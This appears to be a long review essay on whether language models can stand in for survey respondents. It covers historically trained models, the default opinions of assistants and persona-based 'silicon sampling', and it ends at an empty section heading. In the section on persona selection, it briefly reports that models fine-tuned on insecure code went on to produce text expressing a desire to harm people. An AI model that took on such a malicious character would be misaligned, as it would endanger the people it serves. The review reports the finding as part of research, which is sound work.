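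The second method let models answer freely, and the results were very different. Another model scored each answer by comparing it with authentic passages and with wrong ones, on a scale where authentic answers average 90. On the writing tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra 71.4. The chat version of Talkie scored 32.9, which was still higher than GPT-4o, a modern model from 2024. On missing text, Talkie scored 6.3 and GPT-6 Astra 93.0. Underwood and colleagues found that ten points on this scale make a human reader about 5 percentage points more likely to prefer the higher-scoring model's answer. At that rate, a reader would choose GPT-5.6's answer over Talkie's about 69% of the time on the writing tasks.

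The modern models probably didn't succeed by remembering the books. The team avoided famous authors and also masked unusual names in 60 passages from the collection. Four modern models tried to fill in the missing names, and all 240 attempts failed.

But much of the modern models' score doesn't depend on adopting the right point of view. When the team gave GPT-5.4 descriptions of the wrong writers, its score on the writing tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3. The models also exaggerate the differences between past and present. They put "thee" and "thou" into dialogue where nobody would have used them, and they make female characters too pious. Reasoning models can often detect these faults, since they chose the authentic answers over their own weak ones 71% to 84% of the time.

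The first kind of score is more relevant to opinion research, because a pollster needs to know how common each view was, and that requires the model's probabilities to be right. A good free answer shows only that the model can produce at least one thing that a person in a given position might have written. Underwood and colleagues would like to use a model's probabilities to study how manners changed between decades, but they conclude that no model they tested is accurate enough yet.

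### What one library kept

The tests in *Chronologic* compare models with published and preserved writing. How far the results apply to the wider population depends on whose writing it is. Two other projects from 2026 document their sources in enough detail to show how narrow the selection can be.

*A Language Model from 1913* describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on a corpus of 54 billion tokens. Books from Harvard Library's collections, mostly American publications, make up 97.68% of the corpus. To broaden the range, the researchers added parliamentary debates, scientific papers and proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. The Old Bailey texts contain the speech of people who would never have published a book, but they make up only 0.07% of the tokens. The researchers say the model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview".

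The corpus runs from 1700 to 1913, and most of it is from the nineteenth century. Many of its writers died long before 1913, and their text counts as much in training as that of writers who were still alive. Without a date in the prompt, the model's answers would mix the views of several generations, so dating them to 1913 may be too specific.

The team also tried to keep modern opinions out of post-training. Most vintage chat models learn to converse from examples or ratings produced by modern models, which can pass on modern attitudes. TypewriterLM's training answers could contain only words from a historical source passage and a short list of function words such as "the". When asked about 1,168 events from after 1913, the chat model correctly described and dated only about 0.1% of them. But it did so for only 6.2% of earlier events, so failing to recall an event is weak evidence that the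 corpus never mentioned it. Some later text had got into the corpus because libraries often date a journal by its first issue. One such volume led the model to give details of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers warn that modern social values may also have leaked in, which would be much harder to detect than a date.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) trained three small models on 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. The Jagiellonian Digital Library supplied 78.6% of the text. Nearly all of the corpus came through the Internet Archive, and 94.2% of those documents are issues of periodicals. For most of this period there was no Polish state, and its former territory was divided between three empires. Of the Internet Archive documents, 62.0% came from Austria-Hungary, 22.8% from the Russian Empire and 6.1% from the German Empire. The national library's newspaper collection is missing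 because its server blocked access when Kocur was collecting text in the summer of 2026.

Spelling shows how such a selection affects a model. Polish printers used two endings, *-cja* and *-cya*, for the same class of words. The *-cja* ending accounted for 52.0% of cases in print from the Russian Empire, 24.0% from Austria-Hungary and 6.9% from the German Empire. Its share was 28.4% in the whole corpus and 27.3% in the largest model's output. The model had therefore learned the overall proportion well, though the margin of error is wide. But that proportion depends on how much of the corpus comes from each empire. If the main supplier had been a library with mostly Warsaw newspapers, an equally accurate model would have used *-cja* more often. The mix of sources would also affect how often a model expressed any opinion that differed between the empires.

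The Polish models also reproduce the prejudices of their sources. Given the opening "The Jewish question in Galicia", the middle-sized model produced a hostile stereotype of the period, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest wrote in the style of a population study and invented statistics that contradicted each other. Kocur also generated 2,577 texts from neutral openings, and 320 of them mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. This sample is too small to give a precise rate, and five modern models used as judges gave rates that differed by a factor of 6.3. Even a precise rate would describe what periodicals printed, and their readers may have been more or less prejudiced than that.

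A vintage model can also misinterpret a question with no sign of this in its answer. When Kocur asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the largest model answered 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, as if the question were about a union of royal houses. A researcher who asked what people of the period would have thought of a later idea could get a fluent answer about something else.

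### Talking to 1930

Yakura and colleagues used Talkie to study living people. They recruited 240 adults in the United States and Britain. Half talked to Talkie and half to GPT-5.5, and all tried to predict how their model would judge matters such as married women taking paid work. Before and after these tasks, they rated how much people 100 years ago had valued being kind, honest and good. On a seven-point scale, the average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the Talkie group, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group.

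The participants therefore changed their minds about real people after talking to a model, so it is important to know how well the model represents those people. The paper warns that researchers should not treat such a model as a person sampled from a historical population. It describes the model as an extension of what people wrote and preserved, and notes that the ability to write, publish and preserve text was very unequally distributed.

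They made one comparison with real opinion. Eight of the twelve matters that participants judged came from old Gallup polls, and Talkie's verdict matched the majority in the oldest available poll on five of them. This is hardly any evidence either way, because coin tosses would match the majority on five or more of the eight 36% of the time. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Talkie, because Gallup's polls began in 1935, after Talkie's cutoff, and some of the questions are from decades later.

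The procedure also discarded how each model's answers were divided, which is the information a pollster would want most. The team sampled 25 answers from each model on every question, then chose one, usually from the majority, as the model's position. On euthanasia and on hitting children who misbehave, some answers were in favour and others against. If the public of 1930 was divided on these questions, that split might have been informative, but participants saw only the chosen answer.

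### Who writes, and what survives

Two separate selections lie between a group's opinions and a model's corpus. Some members write more than others, and some of what they write is more likely to reach the corpus. Suppose that a share p of a group holds view A and the rest hold view B. If w is the average amount that holders of a view write about it, and s is the fraction of that text that reaches the corpus, then the share of the corpus that supports A is

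q = p·w_A·s_A / ( p·w_A·s_A + (1 − p)·w_B·s_B )

Imagine a town in 1850 that is evenly divided over a new railway. The supporters publish three times as much as the opponents, and libraries keep twice as large a fraction of it. The formula gives

q = 0.5 × 3 × 2 / ( 0.5 × 3 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 × 1 ) = 3 / 3.5 = 0.86

A perfect learner sampled at temperature 1 would generate text supporting the railway 86% of the time. A town where 86% of people supported the railway would leave a corpus with the same proportions if both sides wrote equally often and their writing was equally likely to survive. The proportions alone therefore can't show which town produced the corpus.

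For a living group, a researcher can estimate the missing quantities by asking people who don't write. Jiang and colleagues' survey included Republicans and Democrats who had never used Twitter, so it could in principle show where the tweets were misleading. The tweets came only from active users who followed one party's politicians and none of the other's, and such people are probably more partisan than most voters. Their partisanship would have made it easier to predict which party liked a politician more, but harder to predict by how much.

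For past populations, the corrections are mostly guesses. Diaries and court records preserve some voices that books leave out, but they are selective too. Underwood and colleagues deliberately added writers who are often left out, such as women, a formerly enslaved man, and authors who published English books in Bombay, Peking or Tokyo. They say their test still reflects elite experience disproportionately, and that testing a model of people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would be very difficult.

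Yakura and colleagues suggest a more modest test, in which a researcher trains a vintage model further on one person's writing up to a certain date and then checks how well it predicts what the person wrote afterwards. This would be an out-of-sample test, but it would measure only what the person chose to put on paper, which may differ from what they believed or said at home.

These limits matter less when the research is about the writing itself. Kocur's models are reasonably well suited to studying how Polish periodicals in Austria-Hungary discussed a subject, because those periodicals make up most of their corpus. They are a poor guide to what farm labourers in the same province thought, since few labourers wrote for periodicals. A larger model trained on the same pages would have the same gap.

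## Whose views does a general-purpose model give when no group is named?

General-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Llama learn from a large part of the public web, rather than from a known source such as one party's tweets or one library's periodicals. People who ask them for an opinion usually don't say whose opinion they want, so the model answers in its default voice. That answer may reflect the balance of views in the training text or the choices developers made in post-training. In some tests, it reflects little more than the layout of the question.

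### How a web corpus weights people

Many web corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has scanned the public web since 2008. It collects pages, so people who write a lot and statements that are widely copied are over-represented. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) notes that the archive probably under-represents sites with paywalls or logins. It therefore misses much of what people write only for friends or subscribers.

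English is heavily overrepresented relative to its share of the world's speakers. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 36% of the archive's text pages in August 2026 were in English only and another 25% combined English with a second language. All other languages together made up most of the rest.

Developers then filter the pages for quality, which changes the weights again. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3. The filter is a classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages linked on Reddit from random web pages, so it gives high scores to text that resembles the first three. These sources are themselves narrow. A small number of people write most of Wikipedia. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male, 43% were liberal and 19%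 were conservative. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection, 1% of the sites supplied 75% of the documents, whereas the best-connected 1% of sites in Common Crawl hold about 29% of its text pages.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whose writing the filter scores highest by applying it to articles from American high-school newspapers, which they could match to census data. Their regression predicts that a school in a wholly urban county where 70% of local adults have degrees would score about 12 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than one in a wholly rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. These differences are systematic but modest, and all the background factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

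Subject and style mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and pieces containing words such as "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower than those without. A filter like this could remove some of the text most useful to a pollster, because people often state their views in the first person. The filter also didn't favour reliable news sites over unreliable ones.

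### Pages that no person wrote

Visokay and colleagues estimate that a language model had written or edited some of the text on 24% of text pages in the August 2026 web crawl, and that this share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was higher for pages in English only (33%) than for pages without English (17%), and higher on .com sites (30%) than on government and university sites (about 6%).

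The exact share of AI-written pages is uncertain. In the Pew essay, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English pages in July 2026, though on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Both teams used Common Crawl and the same detection program, but Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages it flagged, while Visokay and colleagues also used a second detector, corrected for both detectors' errors and left out very short pages. It isn't clear that these choices explain the threefold difference between their estimates, but both teams found a steep rise.

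A new base model can learn the style, and perhaps the opinions, of earlier assistants from pages in its training data, before its own post-training begins. What it learns can then affect its default voice.

### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

The standard way to compare a model's default answers with people's comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023). They built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew Research Center surveys, along with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. They gave each question to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, with the options labelled A, B, C and so on. They measured the probability that the model gave to each letter as the next token, rather than having it generate an answer. They left out the option of refusing to answer and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to one.

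They then compared the resulting distribution with the human one:

representativeness = (1/|Q|) Σ_q [ 1 − W(D_m(q), D_o(q)) / (N_q − 1) ]

Q is the set of questions, D_m(q) is the model's distribution of answers to question q, D_o(q) is the distribution among all respondents, and N_q is the number of options. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose everyone surveyed answers "a great deal", the first of four options. A model that always chooses the second option is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, while a model that always chooses the fourth scores 0. The total-variation distance would be 1 for both models. To compare a model with one group, Santurkar and colleagues replaced D_o with the group's distribution.

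The table gives some of the scores for davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had post-trained with human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

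The base models' answers were closest to the views of people who were moderate, had low incomes and were Protestant or Roman Catholic. The answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to the views of people who were liberal, well educated, well paid and not religious, though AI21's post-trained model resembled the base models. People over 65 and widowed people had low scores for similarity with every model.

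Calling a group "closest" to text-davinci-003 can mislead, because the model was further than davinci from every group in the table, including liberals. Each of the 60 groups was also closer to the overall American population than any of the models was. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave one option a probability above 0.99. It expressed approval of Joe Biden 99% of the time, which was the most common answer among Democrats, but their answers varied more.

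Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, using GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one post-trained model from Anthropic, whose answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Here too, the model's answers were often far more one-sided than those of any country's public. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. When asked in Russian, the model still didn't give answers closest to those of Russians.

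Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones show the same geographical pattern. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) tested eight newer models and found them closest to countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile, and further from countries such as Myanmar and Egypt. Changing the language of the question was effective in over 82% of its comparisons. This needn't contradict the earlier result, because answers can move towards one country's opinions and still be closer to another country's.

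### Answers that follow the letter A

Reading a model's opinion from the probabilities it assigns to answer letters assumes that the model responds to what the options mean. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested this with 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey and 43 models, of which GPT-4 was the most advanced. Every model had a substantial tendency to choose whichever option was labelled A. Reversing the two options in the question about sex could make GPT-2 seem to represent a population with far too many women. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), reordering the options similarly changed Llama 2's answers much more than adding typing errors to the questions did.

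To remove these effects, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. The base models then gave nearly equal probabilities to all options on every question, including one about whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to random answers on only 6 of the 25 questions.

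Random answers do surprisingly well on OpinionQA's score. Suppose a group's answers to a four-option question divide 40, 30, 20 and 10%. A model that picks options at random scores 0.83 for that group, while one that always gives the group's most common answer scores only 0.67. For a second group that divides 30, 30, 20 and 20%, the random model scores 0.93 and seems to share the group's views, but it scores higher only because this group is more evenly divided.

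Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the surveys behind both OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Answers to the Pew questions are closest to an even split for people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, and among the furthest from one for people over 65 and widowed people. Random answers would therefore make the same groups look well or badly represented as the base models did. Santurkar and colleagues checked that their results held when they changed the order of the options, but this doesn't answer the objection, because random answers match evenly divided groups best in any order.

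### What remains when the options are removed

The objection applies to multiple-choice questions, so one response is to let models answer in their own words. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emulate or Estimate?* with 59 Pew questions about the economy and three recent open-weight models, each in a base and a post-trained version. Another model sorted the answers into the survey's four categories, but its sorting agreed only moderately well with a human expert's.

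After conversion to OpinionQA's scale, the base models scored about 0.85 to 0.86, random answers 0.81, and the post-trained models 0.77 to 0.81. Base models therefore contain some information about American opinion that the multiple-choice method had missed. But their advantage over random answers is small, and by total-variation distance they beat random answers in only 11 of 21 comparisons. These averages also include prompts that named a group, so they don't isolate the views a model gives when no group is named. The post-trained models scored lower mainly because their answers varied too little.

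After these corrections, it is hard to defend the claim that a base model "has" the opinions of moderates or of people with low incomes. A group's opinions are a distribution of answers, and a base model matches the distribution for the whole country only slightly better than chance. A weaker claim is reasonable for an assistant, which may reliably give the answer most common among liberals. That is evidence of a political lean, but not that the assistant resembles liberals as a group.

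In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured such leans with a method that is harder to distort. They took 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party and put each one to a model in six wordings, including a negated one and one with the opposite meaning. They combined these wordings with 12 instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination. A model that agrees with everything contradicts itself on the reversed wordings, which pulls its score towards zero. The models still showed clear positions on some issues, so the order of the options can't entirely explain their default views.

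### The weights of the corpus

One explanation is that the model repeats the balance of views in its corpus. Ceron and colleagues sampled documents from the training data of three open models and had other language models classify them. Between 4% and 6% of the pretraining documents had a political leaning, and left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.7 to 2.6 times. They also calculated the balance of the documents on eight policy issues as

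(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O is the number that oppose it. With 300 documents in favour and 100 against, the result is 0.5. These values had a correlation of 0.88 with the models' own positions, and most base models already showed the relationship before any post-training.

The correlation fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. It covers only eight issues, and the positions in the corpora were similar on them, so the study can't show whether a different corpus would have produced different opinions. The classifiers are also language models and may be politically biased themselves. On news articles that people had labelled, they missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, which suggests the real imbalance may be larger.

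Text from earlier assistants probably isn't the original cause of the imbalance. The Pile had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents among the pretraining collections, and it dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

### One character out of many

A base model can continue a senator's speech or a forum quarrel, each in a fitting voice. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes post-training as refining one of the many characters a model can imitate, the Assistant. On this view, a model's default opinion is its prediction of what the Assistant would say. The training text still shapes the model's idea of what such a character is like, but the proportions of views in that text matter much less.

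The evidence comes mostly from training that has odd side effects. Models trained to write insecure code also produced text expressing a desire to harm people, and a model trained on archaic bird names gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. Marks and colleagues argue that the training made a malicious character more likely in the first case and a nineteenth-century one more likely in the second. If they are right, training a model to be polite, careful and knowledgeable could also give it the politics that the corpus associates with such people, even if no training example mentioned politics. That would fit the educated, liberal lean of OpenAI's models in 2023, but nobody has shown that this kind of training caused it.

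In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence that post-training can set a model's opinions. They trained the same base models on two different sets of example answers and measured how often the models' answers to contested questions were supportive, opposed or neutral. On immigration, one set raised the neutral share of a small Llama 3 model's answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of this training. The other set left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points. The pretraining corpus was the same, so it can't explain the difference.

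The set that produced neutral answers consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, so the new model had learned GPT-3.5's default way of answering.

Santurkar and colleagues suggested a different source, the people who rate a model's answers, because the groups whose views were closest to those of OpenAI's models resembled the raters for an earlier OpenAI model. Later evidence suggests that raters have less influence. Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions their model resembled. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on preferences usually changed opinions less than training on example answers did, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar positions. However, one method of training on preferences raised support on climate change by 27 points.

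### Machine bias

Both explanations depend on the default voice being reasonably consistent. Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* They found that models' answers were strongly biased and varied little on each topic, but that the bias changed at random from one topic to the next. They say that the answers to any one question come from a small region of social space, and that this region changes between questions. A model might answer like a young graduate on taxes and like a retired farmer on crime, without representing either.

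Other research partly supports this. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found most models favour particular policies, but found too little evidence to conclude that they have a consistent ideology. Even text-davinci-003, which was liberal on average, was closest to conservatives on religion.

Machine bias may be compatible with the correlation of 0.88, even though random biases shouldn't follow the corpus, because Ceron and colleagues averaged over many statements (about 30 per issue if the 239 were evenly spread). If a model's position on each statement has a random error of 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1, the error in an average of 30 is 0.5/√30, or about 0.09. A pollster who asks a single question gets the full error of 0.5. A model could therefore follow the corpus on broad issues and still be badly wrong on individual questions.

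### Experiments that would separate them

A researcher could test the influence of the corpus by training two base models on corpora that differ only in political balance, then giving both models identical post-training. If the resulting assistants' views differed in the same direction as their corpora, the corpus would be responsible. Bhatia and colleagues have done the reverse experiment, keeping the corpus the same and varying the post-training, which provides the best causal evidence so far about the views a model gives by default.

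To show that post-training selects a character rather than only teaching separate opinions, a researcher would have to test the model on subjects that were not in the post-training data. For example, they could train a model to take conservative positions on taxes alone, then ask it about immigration, religion and policing. Its answers on those subjects should become more conservative if it has taken on a conservative character, and stay the same if it has only learned answers about taxes.

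The machine bias hypothesis predicts that a model's closest group will depend on which questions the researcher asks. One could test this by randomly splitting a large set of questions in half and finding which of five ideological groups each model is closest to in each half. One would first subtract from each group's score the score that random answers would get, so that evenly divided groups have no advantage. The same group should come first in both halves for little more than one in five models if the bias is random, and for nearly all models if they have a consistent lean.

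## Does naming a group in the prompt produce that group's opinions?

A pollster can ask a model to answer as somebody else instead of giving its default opinions. Most silicon sampling does this with persona prompts, such as "You are a 45-year-old woman from Ohio with a college degree who votes Republican". If the corpus contains enough writing by or about such people, the persona should move the model's answers towards their views. In tests on dozens of models, naming a group usually changes the answers, but the differences between simulated groups are often too large or too small, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

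### The first silicon samples

Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They turned the recorded traits of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, including age, race, ideology and party, into a short first-person description of each respondent. GPT-3, a base model from 2020, then continued each description with a vote. The researcher decides how many people of each kind the sample contains, which solves one problem with web corpora, but the procedure doesn't correct how people of each kind are described in the corpus.

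The team used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for a model's ability to reproduce the links between people's traits and their views, and set four criteria for it:

- Readers can't tell the generated answers from human ones.
- Readers can infer the persona's traits from the answers.
- The answers follow naturally from the persona in tone and content.
- Across the whole sample, traits, ideas and behaviour are related as they are among real people.

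Only the last criterion is relevant to whether a poll would be accurate. A model could meet the other criteria by writing one believable answer for each persona.

GPT-3's vote predictions closely matched the survey results. As Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Tastes without distinction*, GPT-3 gave an average probability of 0.391 to a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012, compared with a share of 0.404 among the survey's respondents. However, a vote is easy to predict from a person's party and ideology, and the 2012 election happened years before OpenAI trained GPT-3.

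Bisbee and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with ChatGPT, asking it to adopt personas from the same survey series and rate social and political groups from 0 to 100. Every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the real one. This is a very weak test, because if ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, a simulated average could be wrong by 30 points and still pass. The averages of two real samples of 1,000 people would rarely differ by more than 3 points.

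The other results were worse. The simulated answers varied too little, and regressions of the simulated ratings on people's traits often led to different conclusions from the same regressions on human data. Small changes to the prompt changed the results, and so did running the same prompt a few months later. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, add that accuracy fell when the personas left out party and ideology, and that later papers have generally cited Bisbee and colleagues as evidence that silicon sampling works, because of the averages.

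Both models are long obsolete, but a newer one had much the same faults. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate the 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey, 30 times each. The questions covered the effects of immigration and whether certain practices are ever morally justifiable. The averages were moderately accurate, but the answers again varied too little. Lam, Voo and Ma also mapped each sample, placing two answers close together if the same people tended to give both. The simulated maps looked little like the human one, so a researcher could not have used them to study which opinions go together.

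### The overall-average baseline

A model's simulation of groups is better judged against a guess that gives every group the survey's overall result than against random answers, which set a low standard.

Suppose that 40% of one group and 60% of another support a policy, and the groups are equally large. Overall support is 50%, so the baseline, which uses that figure for both groups, is wrong by 10 points for each. A model that estimates 20% and 80% correctly identifies which group is more supportive, but it is wrong by 20 points for each group, twice the baseline's error. Its estimate of overall support would still be right, because the two errors cancel.

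A little algebra shows what a model must do to beat the baseline. Let the real shares be m − d and m + d. Suppose the model shifts both groups by b points and multiplies the gap between them by k. Its answers are then m + b − kd and m + b + kd, and

average error of the model = max( |b|, |k − 1| × d )

average error of the baseline = d

The model therefore has to multiply the real gap by a factor between 0 and 2, and its overall level must be off by less than half that gap. Many models fail the second condition. In the example, a model that gives 63% and 67% gets the direction of the gap right and doesn't exaggerate it, but its average error is 15 points.

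*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) makes this comparison for three leading models, using ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered seven areas, including health, crime, politics and technology use. Personas described groups by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers for these groups were less accurate than the overall average would have been. They were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Lam and colleagues cite a similar result from Singapore, where another team's simulated answers were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

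da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, found the same weakness in a larger set of models. They returned to the data behind Boelaert and colleagues' "machine bias" study, which divides World Values Survey respondents into as many as 687 narrow groups by country, year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The questions were about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. The overall-average baseline matched or beat the models in 157 of 164 combinations of model version, question and method of collecting answers.

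The models' median accuracy score was 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The baseline, which used no information about the groups, scored between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question. da Silva and colleagues therefore also checked whether the models' output reproduced the similarities between groups. For every pair of groups, they measured the distance between the two groups' answers in the survey and in the model's output, then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. The median correlation was 0.06, so groups with similar answers in the survey were hardly more likely than other groups to have similar answers in the models' output.

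That number probably makes the models look slightly worse than they are. The survey data come from three waves in five countries, which gives about 46 groups per national survey. A national sample of 2,000 would put about 44 people in each group, and groups that small differ a good deal by chance, in ways no model could predict.

The baseline also requires someone to have run a survey, which a pollster may not have. When no survey exists, a model can still be useful even if it would do worse than the survey's average. But people often propose silicon sampling for groups that are too small to show up well in an existing national poll, and in those cases the baseline is already available.

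Silicon samples have a better reputation for whole populations than for groups, partly because errors cancel out in the overall result. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* says that the company's earlier simulations came within four points of the overall result on common political questions, while the error for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in finding faults in simulated ones. Some of the largest errors may also come partly from sampling error in the human survey, since a subgroup of 25 people has a standard error of about 10 points.

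### Groups that look too different

In September 2026, Pew Research Center tested digital twins, simulated respondents each built from one real person's data. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) reports that the twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

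These faults often go together. If a model gives nearly every member of a group the group's most common answer, it makes the group look almost unanimous and exaggerates its difference from groups with a different majority. In an experiment that Futurism describes, GPT-4o-mini overstated Black respondents' disapproval of Donald Trump by 15 points. A campaign relying on that number would have greatly underestimated how many Black voters were open to Trump.

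Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured exaggeration on two surveys: the General Social Survey of Americans and the World Values Survey, with data from 63 countries. They used four models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each question they calculated

η² = variation between groups / total variation in answers

η² is the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% for real Americans and up to 67% for the models.

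Those are extreme cases. On the American survey, the median difference between a model's η² and the human η² was 0.03 to 0.10, depending on the model and the prompt. But it was positive for every model, and the larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest.

Chen and colleagues also looked at how this would affect a decision, such as when a company or campaign wants to find the group most in favour of something. The models inflated the gap between the highest and lowest groups by a factor of two to four, and picked the wrong group as the highest in 50% to 72% of cases. By the algebra above, doubling a gap is enough to make the models' estimates no better than using the overall average for every group.

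Chance may explain part of the inflation. The models' gaps came from about 100 respondents per question, and the human gaps from the full surveys. If those 100 formed four groups of 25, and a model answered "yes" half the time for every group, the highest and lowest groups would still differ by about 20 points on average. Picking the wrong group as the highest also matters little when the top two are nearly tied. Neither point accounts for an η² of 67% where the real one is 1.5%.

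The team also compared the models' predictions of individuals' answers with those of a simple lookup table, which picks the most common answer among real people with similar traits. On the American survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model only tied with it. On the World Values Survey, the models were 11 to 22 points less accurate than the table.

Much of the exaggeration seems to come from party labels. Shor and colleagues compared 18 models with a large American election survey and found that the models relied heavily on each person's party. There was much less evidence that they used other traits properly. This reliance on party hurts accuracy most for people with unusual combinations of traits. Accuracy fell substantially for groups such as Black Republicans, whom pollsters find hard to reach and might most want to simulate.

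Stereotypes also appear outside politics. Ma and colleagues created personas to simulate 9,249 respondents to a 2012 American arts survey and asked them whether they liked each of 17 kinds of music. The personas liked too many kinds. Their tastes reflected outdated links with class and caricatures of gender and race.

### Groups that look too similar

In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) came to the opposite conclusion. They used survey answers from 1,000 members of a Pew panel, who were asked about economic inequality, and 1,513 Americans in an international survey about national identity. Each prompt contained up to 15 facts about one respondent, such as age, religion and income, and that person's answers to eight questions. Eleven open-weight models then assigned a probability to each possible answer to a new question.

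The team selected pairs of groups whose real answers differed by at least five points and by more than chance could explain. In both surveys, the typical model produced differences only about a fifth as large as the real ones. In the Pew panel, it missed 55% of the differences altogether. For example, the share who thought Washington should not make it a priority to narrow economic gaps was 20 points lower among Black respondents than among White ones. Seven of the eleven models put the two groups within five points of each other, even though the prompt stated each person's race.

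The profiles and earlier answers in the prompts contained some of the missing information. An ordinary statistical model given the same facts recovered 74% of the typical difference in the Pew panel and 55% in the other survey. This is a demanding comparison, because the statistical model had also learned from other panel members' real answers to the same questions.

The errors depended on the topic of the question. The typical model reproduced 76% of the group differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of those in attitudes, such as views on the causes of inequality. The statistical model reproduced 92% and 77%, respectively. Circumstances follow fairly directly from income and age, so a model can predict them from the profile. Attitudes vary much more within each group, and predicting them requires information about how common each one is.

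In the Pew panel, the models made their worst errors on religion. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven models reversed this difference. In the survey on national identity, almost half of the clear differences that the models showed between ethnic origins were in the wrong direction.

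Wang and colleagues then tested whether the models were relying on a respondent's earlier answers or on the demographic profile. They kept each respondent's eight earlier answers but replaced the profile with another respondent's. In reality, people with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account. When the team grouped the typical model's answers by the income shown in the prompt, the difference was 51 points. When they grouped the same answers by the respondents' real incomes, it was 2 points.

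The income label therefore influenced this difference far more than the real earlier answers did. Label-following also makes silicon samples hard to check. A researcher might test whether simulated rich and poor personas differ as expected, but the model could pass using only the income label and none of the other information in the prompt about each person.

### Why the studies disagree

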